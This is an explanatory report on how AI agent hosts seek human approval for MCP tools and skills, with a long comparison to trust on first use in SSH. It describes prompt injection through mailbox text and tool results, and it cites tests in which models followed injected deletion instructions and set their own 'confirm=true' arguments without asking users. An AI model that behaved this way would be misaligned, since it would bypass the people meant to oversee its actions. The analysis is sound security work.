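# Human approval and trust on first use for AI agent tools, and what habitual clicking does to them

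## What does a person approve when an agent gets a new tool?

An AI agent is a language model in a program that lets it act by calling tools, such as running commands or sending mail. The person works in a host, the application that runs the model, shows dialogs and forwards tool calls. Agents gain abilities when somebody connects a new tool to the host. The usual safeguard is human approval, in which the host shows the person what is about to happen and continues only if the person agrees. The host often remembers the answer. Security engineers call a version of this in older systems trust on first use, which means accepting an unknown party at first contact and raising an alarm only if it later changes.

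Getting a single tool to work usually takes several approvals. They cover different things and last for different lengths of time, and they are easy to confuse. Following one tool from installation to daily use helps to distinguish them.

### A mail server, from installation to daily use

Suppose a developer wants Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, to mail test results to a colleague. She needs an MCP server, which is an outside program that offers tools to hosts through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), the common standard for such connections. The server can run on her own machine or on someone else's. The mail server in this example is fictional, but the steps follow what Anthropic documents for Claude Code in late 2026.

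The server's publisher gives her a launch command, which she pastes into Claude Code's own command for adding servers:

`claude mcp add --transport stdio mail -- npx -y @example/mail-server`

Her computer will run everything after the double dash. In this case, `npx` fetches a package from a public registry of JavaScript code and starts it. The publisher included `-y` in the line, which approves the installation in advance, so `npx` skips the prompt that would let her decide whether to install the package.

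Typing the command was her consent, and no dialog about the server appears at this point. Claude Code prints a line beginning with "Added", which confirms only that it has written the configuration. By default, the entry goes into a file in her home directory and applies only to the current project. She could also have made the server available in all her projects, or put it into `.mcp.json`, a file at the project's root that her teammates receive along with the code. Anthropic tells users to verify that they trust each server before connecting it, but leaves it to them to decide how.

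When Claude Code connects, it starts the program and requests a list of tools. The server returns a definition for each tool, with a name, a description and an input format. These definitions guide when and how the model calls each tool. In this example, the server offers `search_mail`, `create_draft` and `send_message`. The developer can open a panel that shows the server, its status and the number of tools it offers.

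The server also needs access to her mailbox. She typically gives a local program a password or key when she adds it, while a remote service usually sends her to a browser page to sign in and consent. Microsoft's *MCP configuration reference* for the code editor VS Code distinguishes signing in, which grants access to an external service, from trusting the server to start and from approving individual tool calls. The same distinction applies to other hosts.

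The first dialog about mail appears when the agent tries to send some. In the mode that Anthropic calls Manual, Claude Code stops, shows what the model is about to do, and offers a choice of answers. In Anthropic's example, the agent is about to run a project's tests, and the person can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", "Yes, and switch to auto mode" or "No". Suppose the developer gets a similar choice for her mail. She checks the recipient and the text, finds nothing wrong, and picks the answer that stops Claude Code from asking again. When Claude Code saves such an answer permanently, it writes a rule into a settings file at the root of the repository (the version-controlled folder that holds the project), and the rule applies to later sessions anywhere in that repository.

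While the agent works in that repository, it may now send any text to any address from her account without asking. It still has to ask before it searches her mailbox, because the rule covers only the sending tool. In Claude Code, a rule for one MCP tool consists of the server's name and the tool's name, here `mcp__mail__send_message`. A rule for a shell command can include a pattern in parentheses that narrows it, but Claude Code skips any MCP rule with parentheses when it loads a settings file, so she can't save "messages to this colleague" as a rule. She could narrow the permission with a hook, a script that inspects each call before it runs, but she would have to program it herself because the dialog doesn't offer that option.

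### Local servers, remote servers and skills

The prompt about `send_message` covers only the call that the model makes through the host. A local server is an ordinary program running with the developer's rights, so unless something confines it, it can read her files or open network connections whether or not the model calls it. Microsoft's *Add and use MCP servers in VS Code* warns that local servers can run code on the user's machine, and advises reviewing the publisher, the command and the requested access before installing or starting one. For a local server, the approval at installation matters most, because refusing to send a particular message later does not stop the program from running.

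VS Code can run a local server in a sandbox, which limits the files and network addresses the server can reach. The option is available on macOS and Linux and must be turned on in the server's configuration. VS Code automatically approves a sandboxed server's tool calls, on the grounds that the server runs in a controlled environment. The mail server in the example would still need access to the mail provider. The sandbox would therefore protect the developer's files, but the server could send an unwanted message without a prompt.

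A remote server runs no code on her machine. It receives whatever the model puts into a call, uses the access she granted at sign-in, and returns text to the model. The model may treat sentences in that text as instructions, a problem called prompt injection. Anthropic warns of this for servers that fetch outside content, and other people wrote most of the text in a mailbox. Microsoft's *Manage approvals and permissions* therefore separates the decision to run a tool in VS Code without a confirmation dialog from the decision to let the tool's result into the conversation without review, so a person can skip the dialog and still review the result.

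A skill is a folder of written instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads to learn a task. A skill for release announcements might tell the agent to summarise the latest changes and send them to a mailing list. A skill without scripts doesn't run code or contact anyone itself. It changes what the model does with the tools it already has, so its effects depend on what the person has already allowed. With the developer's rule in place, the agent can email the list without showing a dialog, whereas in a fresh repository the same skill would trigger a prompt.

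Skills with scripts are closer to local servers. Microsoft's *Secure development with AI in VS Code* lists skills, extensions, plugins and MCP servers as things that can include code that runs in the user's environment. A plugin can also bundle skills and servers together, and Claude Code starts a plugin's servers automatically once the person enables it.

### The moments at which hosts ask

Hosts can seek consent at six moments:

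- when a person opens a project folder
- when she adds a server or a skill
- at a tool's first call
- at every later call
- when she chooses some form of "always allow"
- when the tool changes

The folder is on the list because a project can bring its own tools. Zed, another code editor, opens every project in a restricted mode because a project's settings may call for installing and starting MCP servers. Mistral's coding agent Vibe loads a project's own skills, servers and tool permissions only from folders the user has trusted, and Awesome Copilot's *Understanding MCP Servers* describes the same gate for GitHub's command-line agent. OpenAI's coding agent Codex has one too. *Codex CLI v0.147.0* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the August 2026 version added a gate that blocks the use of credentials in untrusted repositories.

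These products are all designed to keep a stranger's folder from starting programs on its own, but they differ in how much the click on "trust" covers. In VS Code, trusting the folder also covers the project's servers, which can then start without a prompt of their own. Claude Code shows a separate prompt for the servers in `.mcp.json`, and while the folder is untrusted it ignores any approvals that the repository's authors have committed for their own servers. In non-interactive runs, where nobody is present to answer, Claude Code loads the project's servers without asking. If the developer had put her mail server in the shared file, a teammate who opened the project in VS Code would have approved its start by trusting the folder, perhaps without noticing that the folder contained a server.

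den.dev's *Visual Studio Code And The MCP Installation Prompt* says that in older versions of VS Code, a one-click install button added a server to the editor's configuration without first showing the user anything about it. Microsoft has since added an installation prompt.

Modes and saved rules determine whether a tool call triggers a prompt, and in Codex so do the labels that a server attaches to its own tools. Codex always prompts the user before it calls a tool labeled destructive. In July 2026 it gained another option, described in *The Writes Mode* (Vaughan, 2026), which runs tools labeled read-only without interruption and prompts for every other tool. Relying on these labels is a weakness because the server supplies them. The MCP specification, as quoted in *MCP Tool Annotations as Risk Vocabulary* (Vaughan, 2026), requires hosts to treat such labels as untrusted unless they come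 from a trusted server. The decision to trust a server therefore affects later decisions about its calls. If the developer used this option, trusting the mail server would include trusting its label that says `search_mail` only reads.

The table is based on the three companies' documentation. The Claude Code and VS Code entries describe the products as of late 2026. The Codex entries come mainly from OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* as of June 2026, with details from OpenAI's *Model Context Protocol* and *Configuration Reference*.

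| Moment | Claude Code | VS Code with Copilot | Codex |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening a project folder | Trust dialog for the folder, then a further approval for servers in the project's shared file | Trust dialog for the folder; the project's servers can start without a further prompt | Loads the project's own configuration only if the person trusts the project |
| Adding a server or plugin | The person's command adds a server; enabling a plugin starts its servers | Servers from outside the project can bring a separate trust prompt | The person's configuration file can switch a plugin's server on or off |
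| First call | In Manual mode, a prompt unless a rule already covers the call | With Manual permissions, a prompt unless settings or saved approvals cover the call | Can ask when a connected app's tool advertises side effects; always asks when a tool advertises destructive ones |
| Every later call | Same prompt until a rule covers the call; no mode automatically approves a tool under an "ask" rule | A setting can require manual approval for a tool, though the effect differs by type of session | Same conditions as the first call; the person can set a server's default to "prompt" |
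| "Always allow" | For answers saved permanently, a rule for the repository | Saved approval for one tool, or for all of a server's tools at once | An "approve" setting for a single tool |
| Tool list changes | Fetches the new list automatically when the server announces a change | Keeps a cached list, with a command to clear it when tools have changed | Approval settings refer to servers and tools by name |

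### How one click becomes a standing rule

A person can approve an agent's use of tools in three ways. A per-artifact approval is one decision that covers a whole server, skill, plugin or project folder, usually made at install or first use. A per-action approval is a separate decision for each tool call, made just before the call runs. A standing rule is a decision made in advance to allow, ask about or refuse a class of actions.

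The developer gave a per-artifact approval when she added the mail server. For the first message, she looked at the recipient and text and gave a per-action approval. The same click also created a standing rule, because the option she chose included "don't ask again". She had enough information to judge the first message, but very little about the later messages the rule would allow, which the model had not yet written.

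Anthropic's Claude Code partly remedies this by offering a lasting approval only when the prompt can show everything the approval would allow. This works fairly well for a shell command, since the button displays the pattern `npm test *`. For a mail tool, only the tool's name describes the permission's scope, which is accurate but leaves the developer to work out that "send message" means any message. VS Code offers narrower approvals for some actions. A saved approval for a terminal command can cover the exact command or a prefix of it, and one for a web page covers only the displayed host, so a subdomain needs a new approval. For MCP servers, its approval manager lets users approve individual tools or the whole server, and approving the whole server extends a decision about the artifact to all of its calls.

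How long such a rule lasts depends on the host. GitLab distinguishes permanent approvals, which are stored in a configuration file, from session approvals, which end when the person closes the editor or ends the workflow. It has also planned to save session decisions to disk as allow, ask and deny entries, but GitLab's *Persistent Approvals Across Sessions* marks that work as on pause. In the editor Cursor, a user's feature request, *Per-chat session approval for MCP tools*, describes having to either approve every call or allow a tool permanently in all chats, and asks for an option in between. With only those two options, someone who has clicked "Run" dozens of times in one chat has good reason to choose the permanent one. In VS Code, even an approval "in this Session" can still hold when the person closes the window and later resumes the session.

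Standing rules can also keep a prompt in place. Claude Code checks deny rules first, then ask rules, then allow rules, and the first match decides. If the developer allowed `search_mail` and `create_draft` and set `send_message` to "ask", she would still be prompted before sending, even if a broader rule allowed the whole server. But she would have to open the permission settings and think about the three tools beforehand, whereas the dialog appears in the middle of a task, when she wants the test results sent.

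Withdrawing consent also takes several steps. The developer can delete the rule from Claude Code's permissions list, but the server stays connected and keeps its access to her mailbox. If she removes a remote server, Claude Code deletes the sign-in tokens it stored but doesn't revoke them at the service that issued them. To revoke them, she has to run a separate logout command before removing the server, and the service has to support revocation.

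## What must be true for an approval prompt to stop a harmful tool?

Suppose the agent in the mail example tries to send a message it shouldn't, because it misread the task or took a sentence in somebody's email for an instruction. The developer's approval prompt stops the message only if six conditions hold:

1. A prompt appears before the tool runs.
2. The prompt shows what will run.
3. She reads it.
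4. She can tell a harmful request from a harmless one.
5. She can refuse at a cost she is willing to bear.
6. The host enforces her answer.

A failure at any point lets the request through, so the probabilities multiply. The following figures are assumptions, chosen only to show the arithmetic. Hosts properly show 90% of harmful requests to the user, which covers the first two conditions. Users read half of those prompts, recognise half of the harmful requests they read, and refuse 90% of the ones they recognise. Hosts enforce every refusal. The share of harmful requests stopped is then:

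0.9 × 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.9 ≈ 0.20

Of 1,000 harmful requests, 100 run without a proper prompt, 450 run because nobody reads the prompt, and 225 run because the reader sees nothing wrong. About 20 more run because the user recognises the problem and approves anyway, perhaps to get the work done. Users stop the remaining 200 or so. They approve about 78% of the 900 requests that reach them, which is the miss rate, the share of harmful or unwanted requests that a reviewer approves.

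Improving a step that already works well changes little. If hosts showed every harmful request, the share stopped would rise from about 20% to 22.5%. It would rise to 36% if users instead read 90% of prompts. Even if all four figures were 0.9, about a third of harmful requests would get through.

The steps also affect each other. A host can make sure harmful calls trigger a prompt by prompting for nearly everything, but users may then read less of what they see.

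### Whether a prompt appears

The MCP specification largely leaves the first condition to host developers. According to Model Context Protocol's *Tools* (2026), a "human in the loop" who can refuse tool calls "SHOULD" always be present. In technical standards, "SHOULD", unlike "MUST", lets implementers set a recommendation aside for good reason. The same page recommends that hosts make clear which tools the model can use, ask for confirmation, and show the user a tool's inputs before calling the server. It requires no particular way of interacting with the user, so a host that never prompts can still implement the protocol correctly.

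A server can also request confirmation by sending a question that the host relays to the user, which is called elicitation. If the host doesn't support elicitation, the server has to either proceed or stop without the user's answer.

The most complete measurement of both servers and hosts dates from November, when Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) read their source code for *When Neither Side Confirms*. For the servers, they took the 200 most popular of 17,554 eligible code repositories in the official MCP registry and drew 800 more at random. A rule-based program found 16,711 tools in these repositories and flagged the ones that looked destructive. The researchers counted a tool as destructive if a call could irreversibly delete or overwrite data, send messages, move money or run arbitrary commands.

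They sampled 366 of the flagged tools. Two language models from different companies independently labeled whether each tool was actually destructive and what confirmation its server required, and a third model resolved differences between their labels. This left 269 destructive tools.

Language models can misread code, so two people labeled 60 of the tools without seeing the models' answers. They agreed with the models on the type of confirmation for 58. When they disagreed about destructiveness, it was always because the models had labeled actions destructive that the people considered reversible or harmless. The flagging program was less reliable. It had missed 83% of the destructive tools in 40 repositories whose tools the researchers listed in full, so the researchers added the missed ones to the estimate.

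With that correction, an estimated 90% of destructive tools have no server-side confirmation (95% confidence interval 82% to 95%). This includes about 70% that have no safeguard of this kind at all and 20% that only carry a label marking them as destructive. Another 9% require a confirmation that the model can supply itself, such as the argument `confirm=true`. When the researchers gave one model an ordinary deletion task, it set that argument on its first call in 135 of 160 runs, before the server requested it and without asking the user. Fewer than 1% of destructive tools try to get confirmation from a person.

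An approval prompt can stop a harmful tool only if the host shows one. The researchers traced what happens to an ordinary MCP call in 41 open-source hosts (25 applications and 16 software kits for building agents), assuming a fresh installation with default settings. Seven hosts, including VS Code, Gemini CLI and Zed, prompt before ordinary calls. Codex decides whether to prompt based on the labels that servers attach to their tools, and Qwen Code leaves the decision to a language model. The other 32 have no approval step by default, including all 16 kits and well-known applications such as Cline, Goose and LibreChat.

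Servers and hosts each seem to leave the approval prompt to someone else. One server for the mapping program QGIS skips its own confirmation by default "because MCP clients gate destructive tool calls themselves", according to its developers' notes. Most of the kits offer an approval option or a place to attach one, but the application's developer has to turn it on. If the server relies on the host to ask and the developer hasn't set up approval, the user never sees a prompt.

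To estimate how often this happens, Yao and colleagues paired each of the 269 destructive tools with each host. In 60.7% of the pairs with the 25 applications, nothing enforces human approval by default. Including the kits raises the figure to 74.9%.

These percentages describe combinations of software and are weak evidence of how often users are in that position. Each host counts equally, however many people use it, and the result closely follows the share of hosts without prompts (16 of the 25 applications, or 64%), so it depends heavily on which hosts are included. Adding seven closed-source applications, including Claude Code and Cursor, lowers the figure for applications to 47.5%, which implies that almost none of the unapproved pairs involve those seven. The researchers classified the seven from documentation because they couldn't read the source code.

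Defaults also change. Anthropic's documentation from late November 2026 lists auto mode as the default for interactive Claude Code sessions in the terminal and VS Code. In this mode, a separate model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks those it classifies as unsafe, although Claude Code still prompts for approval of some actions and applies the user's "ask" and "deny" rules. The developer in the mail example can count on a prompt before her first message only because she works in Manual mode.

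### What more prompts would cost

The table shows the effects the researchers calculated for three possible changes across the 25 applications. The last column covers only tools that the program had flagged as possibly destructive but that turned out not to be, so it leaves out most of the harmless tools a person would use.

| Change | Destructive pairs with no enforced approval | Destructive pairs where the server refuses | Non-destructive pairs where the user gets a prompt |
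|---|---|---|---|
| None (current defaults) | 60.7% | 0.7% | 32.5% |
| Every host relays servers' questions | 56.7% | 0.0% | 35.2% |
| Every host prompts unless a label marks the tool as read-only or non-destructive | 5.4% | 0.7% | 82.6% |
| Every destructive tool refuses if it can't ask a person | 0.0% | 71.0% | 32.5% |

Relaying servers' questions to users achieves little because so few servers send any. Making every destructive tool refuse to run until the user answers such a question would close the gap completely, but most applications can't relay the question, so most of their users' destructive tools would stop working. Some tools would refuse even after the user had approved the call, because a server can't detect that the host has already prompted the user.

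Changing the hosts' defaults works much better. The remaining 5.4% of pairs involve destructive tools that their servers label as safe, the weakness of relying on servers' own labels. Across all hosts, the figure is at least 10.6% when the researchers include destructive tools their program missed.

The drawback is that the share of non-destructive pairs that trigger a prompt rises from 32.5% to 82.6%. In an application that never prompts, users currently have no chance to refuse a call, so even prompts that they mostly ignore would stop some harmful calls. But those users would also have to approve many more legitimate requests, which could make clicking "yes" a habit and would give them a good reason to look for the setting that turns the prompts off. Whether the added protection is worthwhile depends on how people respond to frequent prompts, which can't be determined from the hosts' source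 code.

### Why another study found approval steps in 37.2% of applications

Majeed, Mahmoud and Nadi (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Model Context Protocol Applications*, studied a much larger group of 1,723 applications from GitHub that connect to MCP servers, excluding the smallest and least popular projects. They used a language model to check selected files from each application and record which controls the code contained. It found a blocking approval step, which holds a tool call until the user answers, in 37.2% of the applications. It found a list of enabled servers or tools, which is a form of standing rule, in 77.2%. A fifth of the applications had neither control.

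The remaining 62.8% and the 60.7% in the study by Yao and colleagues measure different things, although they are close. Majeed and colleagues counted applications and looked for an approval step in the code. Yao and colleagues counted pairs of tools and applications, and considered whether a call would reach a person under default settings. An application that ships with its approval step switched off could count as having one in the first study but not in the second.

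Sources disagree about whether the chat application 5ire asks for approval. Majeed and colleagues cite it as an application that asks the user for confirmation, with the options always, never and once. Yao and colleagues list it among the applications with no approval step by default. Its developers may have changed the code between the two readings, or the confirmation may exist but be off in a new installation. A user needs to know the default to tell whether she will be asked, while an organisation that will configure the software itself may care more about whether the option exists.

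### What the dialog shows

The second condition is that the prompt includes the important information. Folder-trust dialogs are a good test of this. In May 2026, *TrustFall*, a report by the security company Adversa AI, compared the dialogs of four terminal-based coding agents. All four agents could start a project's servers once the user accepted the dialog.

| Coding agent | Does the dialog mention MCP? | Does it list the project's servers? | Preselected answer |
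|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | No | No | Trust |
| Gemini CLI | Yes | Yes, by name | Trust |
| Cursor CLI | Yes | No | Trust |
| Copilot CLI | No | No | Trust |

An Adversa AI spokesman told SecurityWeek that a single press of Enter is enough on any of the four, because "trust" is preselected. A user who presses Enter without reading therefore gives the most permissive answer.

Claude Code's dialog used to contain more information. Before version 2.1, it warned that the project's server file could execute code, and it let users trust everything, trust the folder with MCP turned off, or refuse. The version that Adversa AI examined begins "Quick safety check: Is this a project you created or one you trust?" and then states that Claude Code will be able to read, edit and execute files "here". But a local server can also reach files far outside the folder.

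Removing the middle choice also affects the fifth condition. A person who wanted help with an unfamiliar project could previously refuse its servers and keep working. Now that the only choices are "trust" and "exit", refusing the servers at this dialog means not using the agent in that folder. That makes the servers hard to refuse for anyone who opened the folder to get something done.

Help Net Security's *One keypress is all it takes to compromise four AI coding tools* points out that Gemini CLI's list gives a careful reader something to inspect. But the names are weak evidence, because the project's author chooses them and can give any program an ordinary, respectable name.

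*MCP Client Security Requirements for Local Server Installation* (Delimarsky, 2025) sets requirements for hosts that offer one-click installation of local servers. The dialog must show the exact command in full, including all arguments, and warn that running it may be dangerous. The host must let the user cancel and must not proceed until she deliberately approves. These requirements are stricter than MCP's general recommendation to keep a human in the loop, but they apply only to one-click installation.

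Delimarsky acknowledges that users may approve malicious commands despite the warning. On his site den.dev, he argues that there are countless ways to conceal a command, but that users must at least be able to see it before it runs. In the mail example, the command ends in `npx -y @example/mail-server`. The developer can check the spelling of the package name and look up its publisher, but she would have to read the package to find out what the code does.

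### Who writes the text that the user reads

An approval dialog for a tool call usually combines text from three authors. In the mail example, the host's developers wrote the question and the button labels. The server's publisher chose the tool name `send_message`, and the protocol also lets a publisher supply a display title and a description. The model wrote the recipient's address and the message body.

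The user has different reasons to believe each part of the prompt. She already relies on the host to enforce her answer, so relying on its wording adds little risk. The publisher, however, is describing its own product, and she may be reading that description to decide whether to trust the publisher. Even a familiar server name is weak evidence of which server she is dealing with, because the names servers report for themselves aren't guaranteed to be unique, according to the Model Context Protocol specification.

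The recipient and the message body are more useful, because they are the input the server will receive. If the developer sees a stranger's address, she has found a real problem. But she can't see what the server's code does with that input. A tool described as searching her mail could also delete some of it, and the search terms in the dialog would still look ordinary. If the server is remote, she can't inspect its code.

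Many people can't read a complex shell command unaided, so a plain-language explanation may be the only part of the prompt they understand. In 2025, Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code listed such explanations among its safeguards. But if the model that proposed the command also explains it, the misunderstanding that led to a bad command can also lead to a reassuring explanation. The prompt still has to show the command next to the explanation, for people who can check it.

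The display can also differ from what the model receives. Huang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report in *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* that users typically don't see a tool's complete description when the tool runs, and that some approval dialogs don't show all of a call's values at once.

### Whether the host enforces the answer

Refusing a tool call has stopped it in the cases that researchers have tried. Yao and colleagues connected several hosts to a test server with a tool for deleting notes. Two of the hosts, the coding agents Codex and Crush, showed a dialog before any call reached the server, and cancelling the dialog prevented the deletion. The test was small and used a non-malicious server, but it confirms that these two prompts control whether the call goes through.

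A confirmation argument that the model can set offers no such control, though it may look like a safeguard in the tool's definition. The researchers also ran tests in which a tool returned text with an instruction to delete something the user hadn't mentioned. Four of the five low-cost models tested followed the instruction in 479 of 960 runs, using agent kits with no approval step. On the server that required a confirmation argument, the models often supplied it themselves. The fifth model never deleted the extra item, so a developer who relies on the model to resist such instructions may leave an application badly exposed by switching models.

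An approval can also permit more than the dialog suggests. In Manual mode, Claude Code prompts the user before its file tools read or write outside the folder where she started it. Anthropic warns that this boundary is only a permission prompt, and that a shell command she approves can write anywhere her user account can. For the operating system to restrict the command further, she has to turn on sandboxing.

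### Whether accepting the dialog is informed consent

After receiving the TrustFall report, Anthropic declined to treat the behaviour as a vulnerability. According to Adversa AI, Anthropic considers the trust dialog the security boundary for everything a project configures. On this view, a user who accepts "Yes, I trust this folder" has consented to the project's full configuration, including any servers that start afterwards. A server that started before the dialog would breach the boundary, and Anthropic had fixed such a case in 2025. Anthropic assigns responsibility similarly in its public documentation, where it encourages people to write their own servers or use those of providers they trust, and states that it doesn't security-audit any MCP server, including those it reviews for its directory.

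There is a reasonable case for this view. The user knows where the folder came from, which the host usually can't determine. Opening a stranger's project has long been risky because build scripts and tests can also run harmful code. A dialog that warned only about servers might suggest that the rest was safe. The vendor also has to set a limit somewhere, and people can answer "do you trust this project?" without knowing what an MCP server is.

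Adversa AI accepts that Anthropic may draw the boundary where it likes, but objects that the dialog doesn't tell people what they are agreeing to. It argues that a reasonable user takes "trust this folder" to mean trusting the code inside the folder, and wouldn't guess that a program may start at once with access to her passwords and other projects. Adversa AI also compares the dialog with how Claude Code handles another project setting, which turns off permission prompts and triggers a separate red warning with "No, exit" preselected. Anthropic replies that the two settings concern different parts of the product, and that the red warning is an additional layer of defence on one of them.

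Anthropic's argument is about who is responsible once the user has accepted, which a vendor can settle in its terms and documentation. The critics are partly addressing a different question, whether the acceptance was informed, and on that they have the better argument. The answer depends on what the user knew when she pressed Enter, and a user who has never read the documentation can't learn from the newer Claude Code dialog that any servers exist. Gemini CLI's dialog and the older Claude Code dialog both mention the servers, and the products were still usable.

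More disclosure might still stop few harmful projects if most people press Enter without reading the list of servers. The critics' proposals partly allow for this, since they would also give servers their own dialog with "no" preselected, so that a careless keypress does less damage.

Claude Code has a separate prompt that does show the user which servers are in a project's shared file. Adversa AI complained in May that settings supplied with the project could give this second approval in advance, so the user saw only the general question about trust. According to HostTracker's guide to the configuration file, Claude Code saves the answer to the second prompt for that project. A command clears the answer so that the user can decide again after a change, but she has to know that something changed.

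### Runs with nobody present

Many agents work where no one can answer a prompt. For example, a software team might have an agent check every proposed code change on an automated build server. In such runs, Claude Code skips both the folder-trust dialog and the prompt for a project's servers, according to Anthropic's documentation from earlier in 2026. HostTracker adds that cloud sessions and agents built with Anthropic's software kit also load those servers without a prompt.

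Help Net Security describes how an outside contributor can run an MCP server on a build machine by including it in a proposed change. The server starts when the agent checks the proposal, and it can reach any passwords and keys the machine holds. Anthropic's argument about consent is hard to apply here, because no user saw the dialog that was supposed to establish consent.

Hosts differ in what they do when no one is present to approve a tool call. In the tests by Yao and colleagues, Codex blocked every call to the note-deleting tool in a non-interactive run. Crush, which prompts in interactive use, approves calls automatically when it runs non-interactively. Blocking the calls is safer, but a team whose nightly job fails at the first tool call will probably add a standing rule to allow it, and later runs will then make the call without anyone approving it.

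Adversa AI, quoted by SecurityWeek, advises teams that need to run Claude Code unattended to do so only on branches where someone has already reviewed the changes. Approval then happens earlier, during code review, and the reviewer has to notice the new server among the other changed files without a dialog to point it out.

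## How does trust on first use work, and how well did it protect earlier systems?

A host that remembers an approved tool server is using trust on first use, a procedure much older than AI agents. The best-known example is SSH, a program for logging in to remote machines and running commands on them. *Oh SSH-it, what's my fingerprint?* (Neef and Wisiol, 2022) cites a count of almost 21 million SSH services on the public internet in May 2022, so trust on first use has been tried widely and for a long time.

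### The procedure in SSH

Suppose the developer from the mail example logs in to a server called `build.example.org`. Someone on the network path could pose as that server and read her password, so her SSH client has to check that it has reached the right machine. Each server has a public key, which it sends to anyone who connects, and a private key, which it keeps secret and uses to prove that the public key is its own. An impostor doesn't have the server's private key, so he has to use a key pair of his own. The client could detect this if it already had the server's real public key, but at first contact it doesn't.

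The client therefore asks the user. The widely used OpenSSH client says that it can't establish the authenticity of the server, shows a fingerprint (a short code computed from the public key) and asks whether she wants to continue. She is supposed to get the true fingerprint some other way, for example from the server's administrator, and compare the two. If she answers yes, the client stores the key under the server's name. The whole procedure is short:

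```
name = the server name the user typed
key  = the public key the server offers and proves it holds

if no key is stored for name:
    show the fingerprint of key and ask whether to continue
    if the answer is no: disconnect and stop
    store key under name
else if the stored key differs from key:
    show an alarm, disconnect and stop

log in
```

Usually the stored key matches and the user sees nothing. If the key has changed, OpenSSH prints a large warning that someone may be "doing something nasty" or the server may simply have a new key, then disconnects. The warning also gives the file and line that hold the old key. A user who deletes that line can connect again and accept the new key as if for the first time.

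SSH was designed for users who check the key's fingerprint. Users often skip the check, assume that no attacker is present and accept whatever key arrives. *Perspectives*, by Wendlandt, Andersen and Perrig, calls this "trust on first use".

### Four assumptions

The stored key protects the developer only if her first connection reached the real server. If an impostor answered instead, the client stored his key and will keep accepting him. He has to keep intercepting her connections to stay undetected, because the first time she reaches the real server, its key won't match and the client will warn her. By then he has already intercepted at least one connection, and the warning will cast suspicion on the real server.

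The remembered identifier also has to capture what matters to the user. SSH links a key to the name the user typed. The blog post *Why Key Fingerprints are Important* describes a login to `cf.soruceforge.net`, a misspelling of the intended address. The writer accepted the key, the client stored it under the misspelled name, and a stranger's server asked for his password. Machines can also share a key. Kayali, Schmitt and Roesner (2025), in *SSH-Passkeys*, mention a technology company where 30,000 machines do, so a client can't tell them apart by key. And if an intruder takes over a server, the key stays the same even though someone else now controls the machine.

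Legitimate changes have to be rare. If an impostor is present in a fraction *a* of connections to known servers, and the key has changed for a harmless reason in a fraction *c*, the share of alarms that signal an attack is

a / (a + c)

Suppose a server's key changes harmlessly once in 1,000 connections and an impostor appears once in a million. Then only about one alarm in 1,000 is real, and users learn to dismiss them. These rates are invented, but keys do change. Some owners publish their servers' key fingerprints on the internet, and Neef and Wisiol recorded 543 changes to such records in 26 days among about 7,000 domains that had them, though one domain may account for several changes.

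Finally, the user must be able to investigate an alarm. The SSH standard suggests a telephone call. That works for the developer if she knows the administrator, but someone who logs in to a customer's machine at night may have nobody to call. Wendlandt and colleagues point out that a user who assumes every change is legitimate gets no protection from the alarm.

### What the scheme buys, and the case for it

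When the assumptions hold, an attacker has few chances. A developer who logs in to ten servers every day makes 3,650 connections a year. An impostor could succeed at any of them if nothing were checked, but with stored keys he has to intercept one of the ten first connections. The advantage shrinks for people who often connect to new servers, which is why Wendlandt and colleagues consider the scheme weaker for websites than for SSH.

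The main argument for the scheme is its low cost. SSH replaced programs such as telnet, which had no protection against impostors. The established alternative was a certificate authority, an organisation that verifies who owns a server and signs its key. Wendlandt and colleagues describe the expense of running such a system for ordinary servers as a substantial barrier to replacing telnet. SSH didn't need a certificate authority, so administrators could simply install it.

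In *Laurie* (2011), a discussion on the Linux news site LWN, one reader argues that software should store the first key it sees, trust that key afterwards and refuse any other. The reader's reason is that experts can add stronger checks themselves, while unskilled users have only what the software does automatically.

A more rigorous method is little used, which supports this argument. Since 2006, a standard has let domain owners publish their servers' fingerprints in the Domain Name System (DNS), the internet's directory of names. If the owner also signs the records cryptographically, an SSH client can check a new key without asking the user. OpenSSH had supported the method for nearly 20 years, though not by default, when Neef and Wisiol looked up about 136.5 million names. They found fingerprints for 17,672 of them. Only 3,896, or about one in 35,000 of the names looked up, had signed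 records that matched a key on the server. Many of the other names have no SSH server and so nothing to publish, but owners who did publish fingerprints often made mistakes. For *Fix it*, Hennig, Neef and Mayer wrote to 518 owners of German domains about faulty records, and 27% repaired them.

Another LWN reader, djao (2011), went further and argued that nobody checks SSH keys but SSH works anyway. Hennig and colleagues give some support for this. They think the attack is probably limited outside laboratories by what it requires, including a position on the network path, a first connection and a user who logs in with a password. But a lack of known victims is weak evidence of safety, because someone who accepted an impostor's key at first contact would see nothing unusual. Wendlandt and colleagues cite a real case of interception, in which a relay in the anonymity network Tor was caught impersonating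 websites.

### Whether SSH users check

There is surprisingly little evidence on SSH for such a common program. Gutmann's *Do Users Verify SSH Keys?* (2011) has a one-word abstract, "No". He had planned an experiment at two large organisations with several thousand computer-literate users, to see whether they would notice a false fingerprint that resembled the real one. To get a baseline, he asked the IT support staff how many users had called or emailed to verify a server's key when it changed over the past several years. The staff couldn't remember or find a record of a single case. Gutmann dropped the experiment because the baseline was already zero and the result couldn't be any lower.

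This anecdote is telling, but it relies on the memory and records of support staff. Nobody counted how often keys had changed, and the staff would not have known about users who asked a colleague or checked the server directly. Still, the question was about changed keys, which trigger SSH's strongest warning. If even a few percent of several thousand users had called about them, the staff would surely have noticed.

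Later sources also suggest that users often accept fingerprints without checking them, but they give no firm rate. Kayali and colleagues, who tested a replacement for SSH keys with 40 SSH users, list as one of SSH's problems that even knowledgeable users fail to verify fingerprints. They also report that 20% of the participants leaked their own private keys, which is a different and worse mistake. The hosting provider May First tells its customers that blindly accepting the first fingerprint is the most common method and "reasonably secure".

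Some experts do check fingerprints. In the mailing-list thread *Why aren't we using SSH for everything?*, a message posted by Arcieri (2015) includes an account by someone who reads the fingerprints off machines he installs himself and asks administrators for those of remote machines. In the same thread, Ts'o (2015) writes that he doesn't verify fingerprints but signs his servers' keys with a key of his own, so he has only one key to install on the machines he works from. This is in effect a small private authority, which suits someone who runs all the servers involved but doesn't help a stranger connecting to them.

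### Checking keys in Signal and other messaging apps

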